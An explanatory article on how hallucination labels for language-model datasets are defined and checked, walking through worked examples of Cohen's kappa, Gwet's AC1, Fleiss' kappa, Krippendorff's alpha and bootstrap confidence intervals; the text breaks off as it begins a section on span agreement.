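# Inter-annotator agreement in hallucination labelling, and what a single annotator's check can establish

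## How hallucination labels are made and checked

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces fluent text whether or not the text is true. A hallucination is content in a model's output that is false or that is not supported by the source it should be based on. To measure how often models hallucinate and how well automatic detectors catch it, researchers build datasets of model outputs and label each item as hallucinated or not. An item may be a whole answer, a section, a sentence, a single claim or a marked stretch of text (a span). The final label used as correct for an item is its reference label, and mistakes in reference labels carry over into every hallucination rate or detector score based on the dataset.

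The usual evidence for the quality of labels is inter-annotator agreement. Two or more people, called annotators, label the same items separately, and the researchers report how often the labels match. In many datasets, agreement can't be measured for most items because at most one person judged each of them. Where there is an agreement figure, how the labels were made affects what a reader can conclude from it.

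### From a model's answer to a reference label

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes every step of making and checking the labels for 4,000 Arabic questions and answers on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. One question asks which surah (chapter) of the Qur'an has two places of prostration. The verified answer is Surah al-Hajj, at verses 18 and 77. The language model Fanar-1-9B-Instruct answered "Surah al-Hajj, verses 18 and 29", which gets the surah and one of the verses right. Whether this counts as a hallucination depends on choices the dataset's builders made before anyone read the answer.

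The main choice in labelling hallucinations is the definition. An annotator can judge faithfulness, meaning whether the supplied source or reference supports everything in the output, or factual correctness, meaning whether the output is true of the world regardless of the source. Both produce a yes-or-no label called "hallucination", so they are easy to mix up. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the two labels differ. Asked what colour the sky is on a clear day, a model answers "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean", while the reference answer is "Blue". The model's answer is a hallucination under strict faithfulness, because the reference doesn't support "cerulean", but not under factual correctness, because the added detail is true.

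The two rules treat an answer as a set of claims. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if at least one claim is not supported by the reference. Under the factual correctness rule, it is hallucinated if at least one claim contradicts the reference or gets a specific, checkable detail wrong, such as a name, date or number. The rules give different labels only when a claim is true but absent from the reference.

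| Reference | Model's answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | Paris | not hallucinated | not hallucinated |
| Paris | Paris, founded in 1887 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Paris | Lyon | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Blue | Blue, a shade known as cerulean | hallucinated | not hallucinated |

The distinction between unsupported and false content goes back at least to work on news summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted any span that the article did not support as hallucinated. One machine-written summary mentioned the "2016" London mayoral election. The year was correct but appeared nowhere in the article, so they called it a factual hallucination. Their annotators judged support and truth in separate tasks and could search the web for the second. For the best system,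 26.9% of summaries were faithful, and 34.7% were either faithful or unfaithful but true. The failure rate is therefore about 73% or about 65%, depending on whether unfaithful but true summaries count as failures.

Sometimes the source text conflicts with facts about the world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. The model is asked where Holmes lives and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher working on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied passage, while one working on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to state what counts as the truth, how much of that the model was given, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Their own definition counts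 only false claims and allows for "unknown", so it is narrower than the one Maynez and colleagues used.

*HalluTruthQA-4K* counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains even one incorrect, fabricated, unsupported, misleading or contextually inconsistent claim. Verse 29 is wrong, so the al-Hajj answer counts as hallucinated however the definition is read. A true detail that none of the consulted sources supports is harder to label, because the definition covers both false and unsupported claims.

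Next, the builders choose what to label. Bekhouche and colleagues label the whole answer and mark each error inside it with the shortest span that identifies it. In the al-Hajj answer, the span is the two characters "29". Of their 1,789 hallucinated answers, 396 contain more than one marked error, which the answer-level label alone would not show. Builders who label single claims need a rule for splitting text into claims, and Liu and colleagues warn that the splitting should preserve hedges, because "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true".

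Dataset builders also choose which answers annotators see. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) favoured answers that shared the fewest words with a human-written reference when building its TRIVIA+ dataset. This raised the prevalence, the share of answers with real hallucinations, to about 35%. Because that figure partly reflects the selection, it does not estimate how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use.

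Written guidelines then specify how the definition applies to difficult cases. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, a correct main answer with a wrong citation is hallucinated, the same date given in the Islamic and the Gregorian calendar is not an error, and a nonsensical answer is one long hallucinated span. Valjakka and colleagues are more lenient with empty answers and don't label "I am not sure" a hallucination, because it asserts nothing false. The guidelines for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on Arabic hallucination detection, class a wrong answer given with hesitation as an error and not as a hallucination, so a few hedging words can change the label of an otherwise identical mistake.

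Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend developing guidelines in cycles. Annotators label a small batch, then the project leaders evaluate it and revise the instructions or retrain the annotators, repeating this until the quality is good enough. Maynez and colleagues ran two pilot studies of this sort, using articles they kept out of the final data.

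Labelling can be fairly mechanical. Valjakka and colleagues have their annotators read the question, pick out the specific claims in the answer, read the reference, and check each claim against it. Where the reference does not settle a claim, annotators also check outside sources such as Wikipedia. They mark the answer as hallucinated if any claim fails. What annotators can see while they work also matters. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a dataset of outputs edited to contain errors, two native speakers per language compared each original with its edited version without seeing the intended label.

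One person gave the al-Hajj answer its first label, since *HalluTruthQA-4K* had one expert per subject. Two trained research assistants who had taken no part in that stage then reviewed the records. Experts and reviewers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 on the yes-or-no label. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Bekhouche and colleagues rightly computed it before settling any disagreements, since settling them makes the labels match. However, the assistants were reviewing records that already contained a label, which probably made agreement easier to reach than if two people had labelled from scratch.

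The subject's expert, who had assigned the first label, also decided conflicting or uncertain cases. Klie and colleagues list other ways to settle conflicts: a further reader decides, the majority wins, or a statistical model estimates the most likely label from all the votes. Majority voting was the usual method in the dataset papers they examined, and they found only three datasets that reported using a statistical model. The threshold for a vote also matters. *PerHalluEval* (2025), a Persian benchmark, kept an item in its hallucinated set if at least two of three annotators flagged it, and dropped the rest. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common, so a two-of-three rule could only have raised their rates.

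The published record for the al-Hajj answer contains the question, the model's answer, the verified answer, the label, the position of the span and a written explanation. None of the dataset's principal fields records the reviewer's original opinion, so someone who downloads the data cannot tell from those fields which labels two people accepted immediately and which they disputed.

### Reliability and validity

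Labels are unreliable if labelling the same items again would give different results, and invalid if they do not measure what the dataset is meant to measure. Within reliability, Klie and colleagues distinguish stability from reproducibility. Stability means that similar cases get similar labels from the start of a project to its end. Reproducibility means that different annotators with the same guidelines arrive at the same labels. One person can test stability by relabelling old items, but testing reproducibility requires another annotator.

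A dataset with only one of these properties is not much use. If two annotators both take "not in the reference" to mean "hallucinated", they will always agree about the cerulean answer, but their label will be wrong in a dataset about factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues note that in their own field, agreement between people who apply the faithfulness rule does not show that the labels measure factual correctness. If the definition is sound but annotators apply it erratically, an item's label depends on who read it, and a detector can gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to its quality.

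Klie and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. Nobody can measure validity directly, so researchers often have to use agreement as a substitute. Even datasets widely used as benchmarks for years can contain wrong labels. Klie and colleagues cite re-examinations that put the share of wrong labels at 6.1% in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a dataset for recognising names in text, and at 23.9% in TACRED, which covers relations between entities. Neither dataset concerns hallucination.

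### The main checking designs

Hallucination datasets check their labels in a handful of ways, often in combination.

- Several people label every item. In *PerHalluEval*, three annotators labelled all 4,000 question-answering items and all 4,000 summarisation items. This observes where people differ across the whole dataset, item by item.
- One main annotator labels everything and a second labels an overlap subset. Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers and another label 300 of them; the two agreed on 271, for a kappa of 0.81. This observes how far two people differ on the subset, and the remaining 600 labels rest on one reading each.
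- One person checks a sample of machine-made labels. For *CrossHallu* (2026), an expert fluent in Arabic and English labelled 180 items without seeing the labels that OpenAI's model GPT-4o had given them, and matched 91.1% of them. This observes how often the machine and that one person coincide.
- Experts review the labels or a sample of them. For *ClinHallu* (2026), a medical benchmark, two evaluators with medical backgrounds labelled a 10% sample. On whether answers were correct, they agreed with each other 96.2% of the time and with the automatic judge 94.0% of the time on average. This observes whether people with relevant knowledge accept the labels they look at.
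- Somebody adjudicates. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* the subject expert ruled on the cases that the review had thrown up. This observes how a further reading settles known conflicts, and it never reaches an item on which everyone made the same mistake.

### How often researchers report agreement

Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed how researchers carry out and report human evaluations of hallucination. They automatically searched 12,418 papers published from 2019 to 2024 in major language-processing conferences and journals, and found 731 that mentioned both hallucination (or "confabulation") and some form of human evaluation. They ranked these by how often the terms occurred, giving priority to papers that used them in the abstract, and read the top 150. After removing papers that were off topic or reused older annotations, they had 61 papers containing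 64 separate evaluations.

Of the 64, 27 reported no agreement figure, 20 reported high agreement (above 0.60 on the reported statistic), 15 medium (0.36 to 0.60) and 2 low (up to 0.35). The kappas quoted above are all high by these cut-offs. TRIVIA+ would count as medium, with a kappa of 0.46 on the cases that received three independent votes.

Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that low agreement figures are rare because researchers who get them choose not to publish them, and that peer review may encourage this. The survey's data are consistent with this suspicion but cannot confirm it. Of the 27 evaluations that reported no agreement figure, one had a single annotator and seven did not state how many they had, so the other 19 could apparently have reported one. If all 19 had found low agreement, low results would outnumber high ones by 21 to 20. This is an extreme case, not an estimate,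 but it means that the reported figures are a poor guide to how well people usually agree about hallucinations. Schmidtová and colleagues add that low agreement need not mean careless work, since some items are ambiguous, and they ask reviewers not to reject papers for it.

Other gaps make the reported figures hard to interpret. Only 22 evaluations described any quality assurance, such as a pilot study or annotator training, and five papers did not define hallucination. Under one definition, annotators were to give a 0 for "no stuff that is not factual". In most evaluations, annotators checked outputs against the input text. Seven papers used outside knowledge, and in 11 papers the surveyors could not tell what annotators had checked against.

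The survey's own counts received a fairly light check. Each paper had one annotator, who was an author of the survey, and the team did not measure inter-annotator agreement, citing the time required. They discussed borderline cases in meetings, and two of them later reviewed all the annotations. A few misreadings probably would not change the broad picture, but small errors can survive this kind of review. For example, the survey's text reports 22 evaluations with quality assurance, while its charts add up to 23.

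## How agreement statistics are calculated

The simplest measure of agreement is observed agreement, the share of items that annotators label the same way. It is high whenever one label is rare. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives the example of annotators looking for passages about the renaming of a gene, which make up about 200 of the 19,000 words in a text. If two annotators each marked 200 words, with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text, because neither marked the rest. Hallucinations can also be rare, so a high percentage may mean only that both annotators found no hallucination in most of the answers.

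Chance-corrected statistics subtract the agreement that two people would reach if their labels had nothing to do with the items. These statistics differ in how they estimate that baseline. On the same labels, one can come out near 0.2 and another near 0.9.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose annotators A and B each label the same 100 answers as hallucinated or not hallucinated. Each annotator labels half the answers as hallucinated.

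| Balanced set | B flags | B clears | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flags | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A clears | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Observed agreement, Po, is (45 + 45)/100 = 0.90. To get expected agreement, Pe, keep each annotator's flag rate and assume that A's label gives no information about B's. Both would then flag 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the answers and both would clear another 25%, so Pe is 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above this baseline, divided by the most there could be:

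κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

A kappa of 0 means agreement is at the baseline, and a negative kappa means it is below. Valjakka and colleagues' overlap subset is a real case similar to this one, with a kappa of 0.81 and an expected agreement that is also about one half.

Now suppose hallucinations are rare and each annotator flags only seven answers.

| Rare set | B flags | B clears | Total |
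| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flags | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| A clears | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Observed agreement is still 0.90. But two annotators who each flagged 7% of answers at random would both leave 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of them unflagged and both flag another 0.5%, so Pe is about 0.87. Kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. Random labelling at these rates would produce agreement on about 87 of the 100 answers. The annotators agreed on 90, which is about 3 more than chance out of a possible 13.

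A more direct measure is agreement on the hallucinated class alone. The annotators gave 14 flags between them, and 4 of those were on the two answers they both flagged, so agreement is 4/14, or 0.29. The same calculation for clears gives 176/186, or 0.95. The annotators mostly disagree about which answers are hallucinated but agree almost completely about which are fine, mainly because nearly all of them are.

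### The dispute over rare hallucinations

Some statisticians think a kappa of 0.23 is too low for two people who gave the same label 90% of the time. This problem is usually called the kappa paradox, and the best-known alternative to kappa is Kilem Gwet's AC1. Gwet explains the reasoning in AgreeStat's handbook chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*.

Gwet's complaint is about the baseline. Kappa's expected agreement of 0.87 would be right if the annotators had labelled every answer without regard to its content. Real annotators recognise most cases and guess only on the hard ones, so luck can account for only a small part of their agreement. AC1 tries to estimate that part in three steps:

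- An annotator who can't decide chooses as if by tossing a fair coin. Where at least one of the two is guessing, they agree by luck half the time.
- Nobody knows what share of answers involves guessing, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels divide. If π is the average flag rate, the estimate is 4π(1 − π). It equals 1 when annotators flag half the answers and 0 when they give every answer the same label.
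- Expected agreement is half of that share, 2π(1 − π).

AC1 has the same form as kappa, with this expected agreement in place of Pe. In the rare set π is 0.07, so the estimated share of guessing is 0.26 and expected agreement is 0.13. AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.13), or about 0.89. In the balanced set expected agreement is 0.50 for both statistics, so AC1 equals kappa.

| | Balanced set | Rare set |
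| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on hallucinated answers | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Agreement on clear answers | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The gap also appears in real data. In the chapter's example, two clinicians sorted 100 patients with back pain into three types and agreed on 65. Kappa was 0.32 and AC1 was 0.53.

Kappa's instability is another point in Gwet's favour. If each annotator had flagged one more of the ten disputed answers in the rare set, kappa would have doubled to 0.46, while AC1 would have risen only from 0.89 to 0.91. Such sensitivity to two answers out of a hundred makes kappa hard to use as a quality mark.

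Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1's correction for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two independent annotators with flag rate π will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As labels become more lopsided, chance agreement becomes more likely, so the correction should grow, but AC1's shrinks. For a fixed level of observed agreement, kappa falls as hallucinations become rarer, while AC1 rises.

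AC1 can therefore be high even when the labels have no relation to each other. Two annotators who each flagged 7% of answers at random would get an average kappa of 0 but an AC1 of about 0.85. The rare set's 0.89 is only slightly higher. Vach and Gerke also work through the worst possible case for two raters who each give one label 90% of the time. In hallucination labelling, this would mean that each annotator flags 10 of 100 answers and they never flag the same one. Their AC1 would be 0.76 and their kappa would be −0.11.

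Gwet tested AC1 on simulated populations and reports very satisfactory results. Vach and Gerke reply that the "true" agreement in that test came from the same model of guessing used to derive AC1, so it is no surprise that AC1 came closer to it than kappa did.

The disagreement is about whether lopsided labels are evidence that annotators knew what they were doing. Gwet argues in the chapter that they are, because if raters put every subject in one category, the rating can't be a matter of chance. That may be reasonable for a diagnosis that clinicians make only on clear signs. It is much less convincing for hallucination labelling, where an annotator who skims the answers and clears nearly all of them produces the same lopsided labels as one who checks every claim, and AC1 would be high in both cases.

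Kappa is also easy to overinterpret. The value of 0.23 depends heavily on the 12 answers that at least one person flagged, and it doesn't mean that most of the labels in the rare set are wrong. The observed agreement of 90% is the relevant figure for someone who only wants to know how often a second reading would change a label. But most uses of a hallucination dataset depend on the hallucinated class, and kappa and the 0.29 are much better evidence than AC1 of whether annotators can consistently pick out hallucinations.

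*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, notes that some recent studies with very uneven labels report AC1 alongside kappa. This is better than reporting AC1 alone, but publishing the four counts in the table would be better still, because readers could calculate every statistic above from them.

### Three or more annotators

Cohen's kappa works only for two annotators. With three or more, researchers usually report Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Suppose three people label ten answers:

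| Answers | Flags | Clears | Agreeing pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |

Both statistics measure agreement between pairs of annotators. With three annotators, all three pairs agree on a unanimous answer, and only one pair agrees on a split answer. Seven answers are unanimous and three are split, so observed agreement is (7 × 1 + 3 × 1/3)/10 = 0.80.

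Fleiss' kappa calculates expected agreement by pooling all annotators' labels. Of the 30 labels, 7 are flags and 23 are clears. Two labels drawn at random would match with probability (7/30)² + (23/30)² = 0.642. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.642)/(1 − 0.642), or about 0.44.

The formula for Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is observed disagreement, here 0.20, and De is expected disagreement. De is the chance that two labels differ when drawn from the pool of 30 without putting the first one back, which is 2 × 7 × 23/(30 × 29) = 0.370. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.370, or about 0.46. Fleiss' kappa is 0.44 only because its calculation does put the first label back, which makes the denominator 30 × 30. With thousands of labels, the difference between the two statistics is negligible.

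Alpha can also weight disagreements by their size. If annotators rate the severity of a hallucination from 1 to 5, a researcher can make a disagreement between 1 and 5 count for more than one between 4 and 5. Fleiss' kappa counts every disagreement equally.

Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, an older statistic that also uses a pooled label rate, rather than Cohen's kappa, as Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. The difference matters when one annotator flags more than the other. Suppose A flags 10 of 100 answers, and B flags the same 10 plus 20 more. They agree on 80. Cohen's kappa, which keeps their separate flag rates of 10% and 30%, is 0.41. Scott's pi and alpha, which use the average rate of 20%, are both about 0.38. For two annotators, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa only when they flag at similar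 rates, although James describes the two statistics as equivalent. Artstein prefers the pooled versions for judging a labelling procedure, because a reliable procedure should not depend on who carried it out, and asks researchers to specify which "kappa" they mean.

Missing labels are the main practical reason to choose alpha over Fleiss' kappa. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels on every item, so a researcher has to drop incomplete items. Alpha can use any item with at least two labels. If the third annotator in the example had skipped two of the six answers that everyone else cleared, Fleiss' kappa would be calculated on the remaining eight answers and would drop from 0.44 to 0.39. Alpha would use all ten and go from 0.46 to 0.45.

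Zapf and colleagues used simulated data to test how missing labels affect Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. With half the labels missing at random, kappa was off by more than 20% in all three of their settings, while alpha stayed within 1% of the true value. With a tenth missing, both were close to the true value. But annotators don't always skip items at random. If they skip the answers they find hardest, the data will lack many of the likely disagreements, and both statistics will probably be too high.

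Alpha still can't use items that have only one label, so it describes no more of a dataset than the overlap subset.

| Statistic | Annotators | Incomplete items | Basis of expected agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Dropped | Each annotator's own flag rate |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, the same number per item | Dropped | Pooled flag rate |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, the number can vary | Kept if they have two labels | Pooled flag rate, adjusted for sample size |
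| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Can be kept | Pooled flag rate and a model of guessing |

All four need items with fixed boundaries. When annotators mark spans of their own choosing, researchers use measures of overlap instead.

### A dataset where nearly every item is hallucinated

The Persian benchmark *PerHalluEval* has the opposite imbalance from the rare set. Language models wrote deliberately wrong answers, and three trained undergraduates compared each one with the correct answer and either flagged it as hallucinated or marked it as factual. Of the 4,000 question-answering items, 3,829 (95.7%) were each flagged by at least two of the three and stayed in the hallucinated set. *PerHalluEval* reports an AC1 of 0.89, a statistic chosen for its robustness to uneven labels, and takes this as support for the validity of its labels.

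The reported AC1 is lower than the roughly 0.91 expected if each annotator had flagged 95.7% of the items at random, but this doesn't show that the annotators did worse than chance. The 95.7% is the share of items that a majority flagged, and *PerHalluEval* gives no flag rates for individual annotators. Those rates can't be assumed to be 95.7% either, because if three annotators had each flagged items at random at that rate, a majority would have flagged about 99.5% of them.

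If the AC1 covers all 4,000 items, the published figures limit how many votes could have been split, which narrows down the individual rates. In the two extreme cases, either no annotator or exactly one flagged each of the 171 dropped items. Solving for the average flag rate in both cases gives a range of about 91% to 94%. Random labelling at those rates would produce an AC1 between 0.81 and 0.87, so the annotators agreed more than they would have by chance, though not by much. Fleiss' kappa for the same labels would be between 0.17 and 0.44.

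The same arithmetic implies that roughly 400 to 600 of the retained items each had one annotator who considered them factual, more than twice the number of items dropped. Some of those objections may have been careless mistakes, but the AC1 doesn't show how many.

For summaries, the builders report a higher AC1 of 0.91, with 3,917 of 4,000 items retained. The implied Fleiss' kappa is lower, between about 0.1 and 0.3. AC1 is higher here partly because an even larger share of the labels fall in one category.

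Three annotators also judged whether each question-answering item was specific to Persian culture. The builders reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 for this task and classified 38% of the items as Persian-specific. The 0.87 is strong evidence that people could tell the two kinds of question apart, whereas the 0.89 is weak evidence that they could tell a hallucinated answer from one that was right by accident. Knowing the total number of flags among the 12,000 labels would reduce the range for Fleiss' kappa on the hallucination labels to a single figure.

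### Confidence intervals

An agreement statistic is an estimate from a sample of items, and another sample would have given a different value. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The usual way to calculate one is the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by resampling items from the original one.

A 95% interval for kappa can be calculated by resampling the 100 answers above. Each new set is made by drawing an answer at random with all its labels, putting it back, and repeating until the set has 100 answers. Some answers will appear two or three times and others not at all. Kappa is calculated for each of 1,000 such sets. After the lowest 25 and highest 25 kappas are discarded, the remaining values span the 95% interval.

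The interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for the balanced set, and from just below zero to a little over 0.5 for the rare set. The second interval extends below zero because only two answers in the rare set have a flag from both annotators, and about 13% of resamples contain neither, which makes kappa zero or negative. The rare set's kappa of 0.23 is therefore compatible with no agreement beyond chance, and also with a level that many researchers would call moderate. Reporting the interval is a fairer response to kappa's instability than switching to AC1, because the instability reflects how little information 100 answers with a handful of flags contain about how well people agree on hallucinations.

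Zapf and colleagues compared methods for calculating confidence intervals in 81 simulated settings, with 50 to 200 items and 3 to 10 raters. Bootstrap intervals for both Fleiss' kappa and alpha contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The standard formula for Fleiss' kappa did much worse in most settings, even with samples of up to 1,000 items. The formula is suitable only for testing whether the true value is zero. Gwet also concludes in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that researchers can't use it for confidence intervals, although several statistical packages include it.

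Krippendorff proposed a bootstrap for alpha that draws from a pooled table of label pairs, without keeping each item's labels together. When Zapf and colleagues tested it with 100 items, its nominal 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. They therefore resampled whole items with all their labels, as in the example with slips of paper.

Dataset builders often put one question to several models. If the question is ambiguous, annotators may disagree about every answer to it, so those disagreements aren't separate pieces of evidence. Resampling questions, and including all the answers to each question drawn, accounts for this.

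Resampling whole questions instead of individual answers can widen the interval a lot. Suppose five models answer 20 questions, making 100 answers, and annotators disagree on ten of them. If all ten disagreements concern the same two questions, resampling answers gives an interval for observed agreement of about 84% to 95%, while resampling questions gives 75% to 100%. Real disagreements will rarely be this concentrated, but an interval calculated without accounting for shared questions will usually be too narrow.

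None of these intervals accounts for the choice of annotators. The bootstrap shows how much the result might change if the same annotators labelled different answers. With only two annotators, there is no good way to tell from the data how much the result would change if two other people did the labelling.

### "Substantial" and "almost perfect"

Researchers often describe a kappa value in words. The most common scale comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch: below 0 is poor agreement, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and 0.81 to 1 almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but still recommended them as a useful guide.

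Other scales use different cutoffs. Fleiss called values above 0.75 excellent and values from 0.40 to 0.75 fair to good. Computational linguists have largely adopted a threshold of 0.8 from Krippendorff, who allowed only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. A kappa of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" for Landis and Koch, "fair to good" for Fleiss, and too low for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's rule. The survey of hallucination evaluations by Schmidtová and colleagues would count it as high.

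Even if everyone used one scale, the same value would mean different things for different tasks, mainly because of prevalence. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of hallucinated answers and 90% of sound answers correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of answers whatever the prevalence. Their kappa will be 0.64 ("substantial") if half the answers are hallucinated but 0.25 ("fair") if 5% are, even though they are equally accurate in both cases. AC1 also changes, rising from 0.64 to 0.76. Zapf and colleagues therefore advise caution with general cut-offs and warn that values from different studies may not be comparable.

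Kappa also depends on the number of labels. Two annotators who are each right 85% of the time reach a kappa of 0.49 when there are two equally common labels. With five equally common labels, and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, they reach 0.66. Choosing between five types of hallucination can therefore produce a higher kappa than a yes-or-no decision, even if the annotators are no more accurate.

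The Landis and Koch verbal scale is least suitable for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa and often much higher. Vach and Gerke trace its use with AC1 to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses in 67 patients that Gwet co-authored. Many later papers copied this practice. On this scale, *PerHalluEval*'s AC1 of 0.89 would be "almost perfect", while the Fleiss' kappa implied by the same labels would be between "slight" and "moderate". Vach and Gerke don't rule out using AC1, but think it would need its own scale.

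A high overall value can also hide parts of a dataset where people barely agree. In one study that Artstein describes, four annotators rated how well a computer character's replies fitted a conversation. Alpha was 0.79 both overall and for replies that tried to answer the question, but only 0.10 for evasive replies, which made up about half the data. The overall figure stayed high because the annotators agreed that evasive replies were generally worse, even though they couldn't agree on which evasive replies were better.

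The same thing could happen in a hallucination dataset that mixes answers from a weak model and a strong one. Suppose there are 400 answers from each, and two annotators each flag 95% of the weak model's answers and 5% of the strong model's, choosing at random within each group. Kappa is 0 for each model. For all 800 answers together, observed agreement is 0.905, expected agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 0.81, which is "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. Artstein recommends reporting agreement for each distinct part of the data as well as for the whole, which would reveal the problem here.

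## How definitions and units of text change agreement

An agreement figure describes how particular annotators applied particular guidelines to particular items. *Halluscoring 2026* reports that when only the set of labels changed, kappa on the same HalluTruthQA-4K answers fell from 0.92 for the yes-or-no label to 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the detailed type.

Agreement figures from different datasets are even harder to compare, because the datasets can define "hallucination" differently. Suppose a model describes a picture with "it might be a dog", and there is no dog. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) present SHEEP, a dataset of answers about images. They tell annotators to ignore the hedge and judge the claim, which makes "dog" a hallucination. Under the *Halluscoring 2026* guidelines, a hedged mistake is an ordinary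 error instead. Two teams using these different rules could each reach a kappa of 1 among their own annotators and still give this answer opposite labels.

Prevalence also varies between datasets, and kappa varies with it. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) pools six datasets with marked spans. The average share of words marked as hallucinated in summaries was 3% in one dataset, 15% in another and 47% in a third, which uses outputs from the older systems that Maynez and colleagues studied. Huang and Lane think differences in the guidelines and the models both contribute.

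### Slips, unclear rules and real differences

Annotators can disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the guidelines did not settle the case, or because careful readers can reasonably reach different conclusions. Agreement statistics do not distinguish between these causes, even though they require different remedies.

In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues had four people correct a Chinese answer about the films of the Russian director Andrei Konchalovsky. One of the four mistakenly left in *Russian Ark*, which is by another director. The answer also spelled Konchalovsky's name differently from the question, and some people corrected the spelling while others didn't. This second disagreement reflects a gap in the instructions, which had no rule about variant spellings.

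*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of real disagreement. A train is 2 hours 45 minutes late in the source passage and "almost 3 hours" late in the summary. One careful reader will accept the rounding, and another will object that the passage doesn't support it.

Better guidelines do little about slips, since the annotator already knows the rule. Attention checks, easier access to the evidence and a second reading help more. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed the attention checks. Experts checked 20 annotations per error type and found no error in slightly over half of the marked spans. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in a long source text marked it as an error.

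Reviewers catch some annotation errors and miss others. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a study of translation errors, researchers planted false error marks where no earlier annotator had marked anything, then asked reviewers to revise the markings. Reviewers kept a median of 8.8% of the planted marks for Chinese-English and 13.5% for English-German, and one reviewer kept 78.8%. Revising real human markings still raised agreement between separate groups of annotators.

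When a rule is unclear, annotators need a written decision and some training on it, and the items labelled before the decision need to be revisited. Under the SHEEP guidelines, for example, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is fine if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Annotators sometimes judge different things without realising it. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, two people disagreed about a sentence because one had classified its first clause and the other its second.

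A guideline could also settle the late train, for example by allowing any rounding within 10%. Annotators would then agree more, but the rule would be arbitrary unless it followed from the dataset's purpose. Where it doesn't, a better record is a soft label, which is the share of annotators who flagged the item, so a split between two annotators becomes 0.5. Soft labels are unsuitable when the disagreement comes from a slip. The *Russian Ark* claim would get 0.75, although it is undoubtedly false.

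Annotators can discuss their conflicting labels to find out why they disagreed. Those who made a mistake will usually withdraw their label, and those who read the rule differently will notice. Bao and colleagues held such discussions in a second round and encouraged annotators to keep their labels if they were confident. Krippendorff's alpha was as low as 0 in the first round and rose considerably in the second. Many of the early disagreements were probably mistakes or misunderstandings, although some annotators may have deferred to a colleague.

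### Measuring agreement on spans

Suppose a model's biography of Marie Curie contains the sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911." Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911, so the sentence is false. Annotator A marks "in 1911" and annotator B marks "1911".

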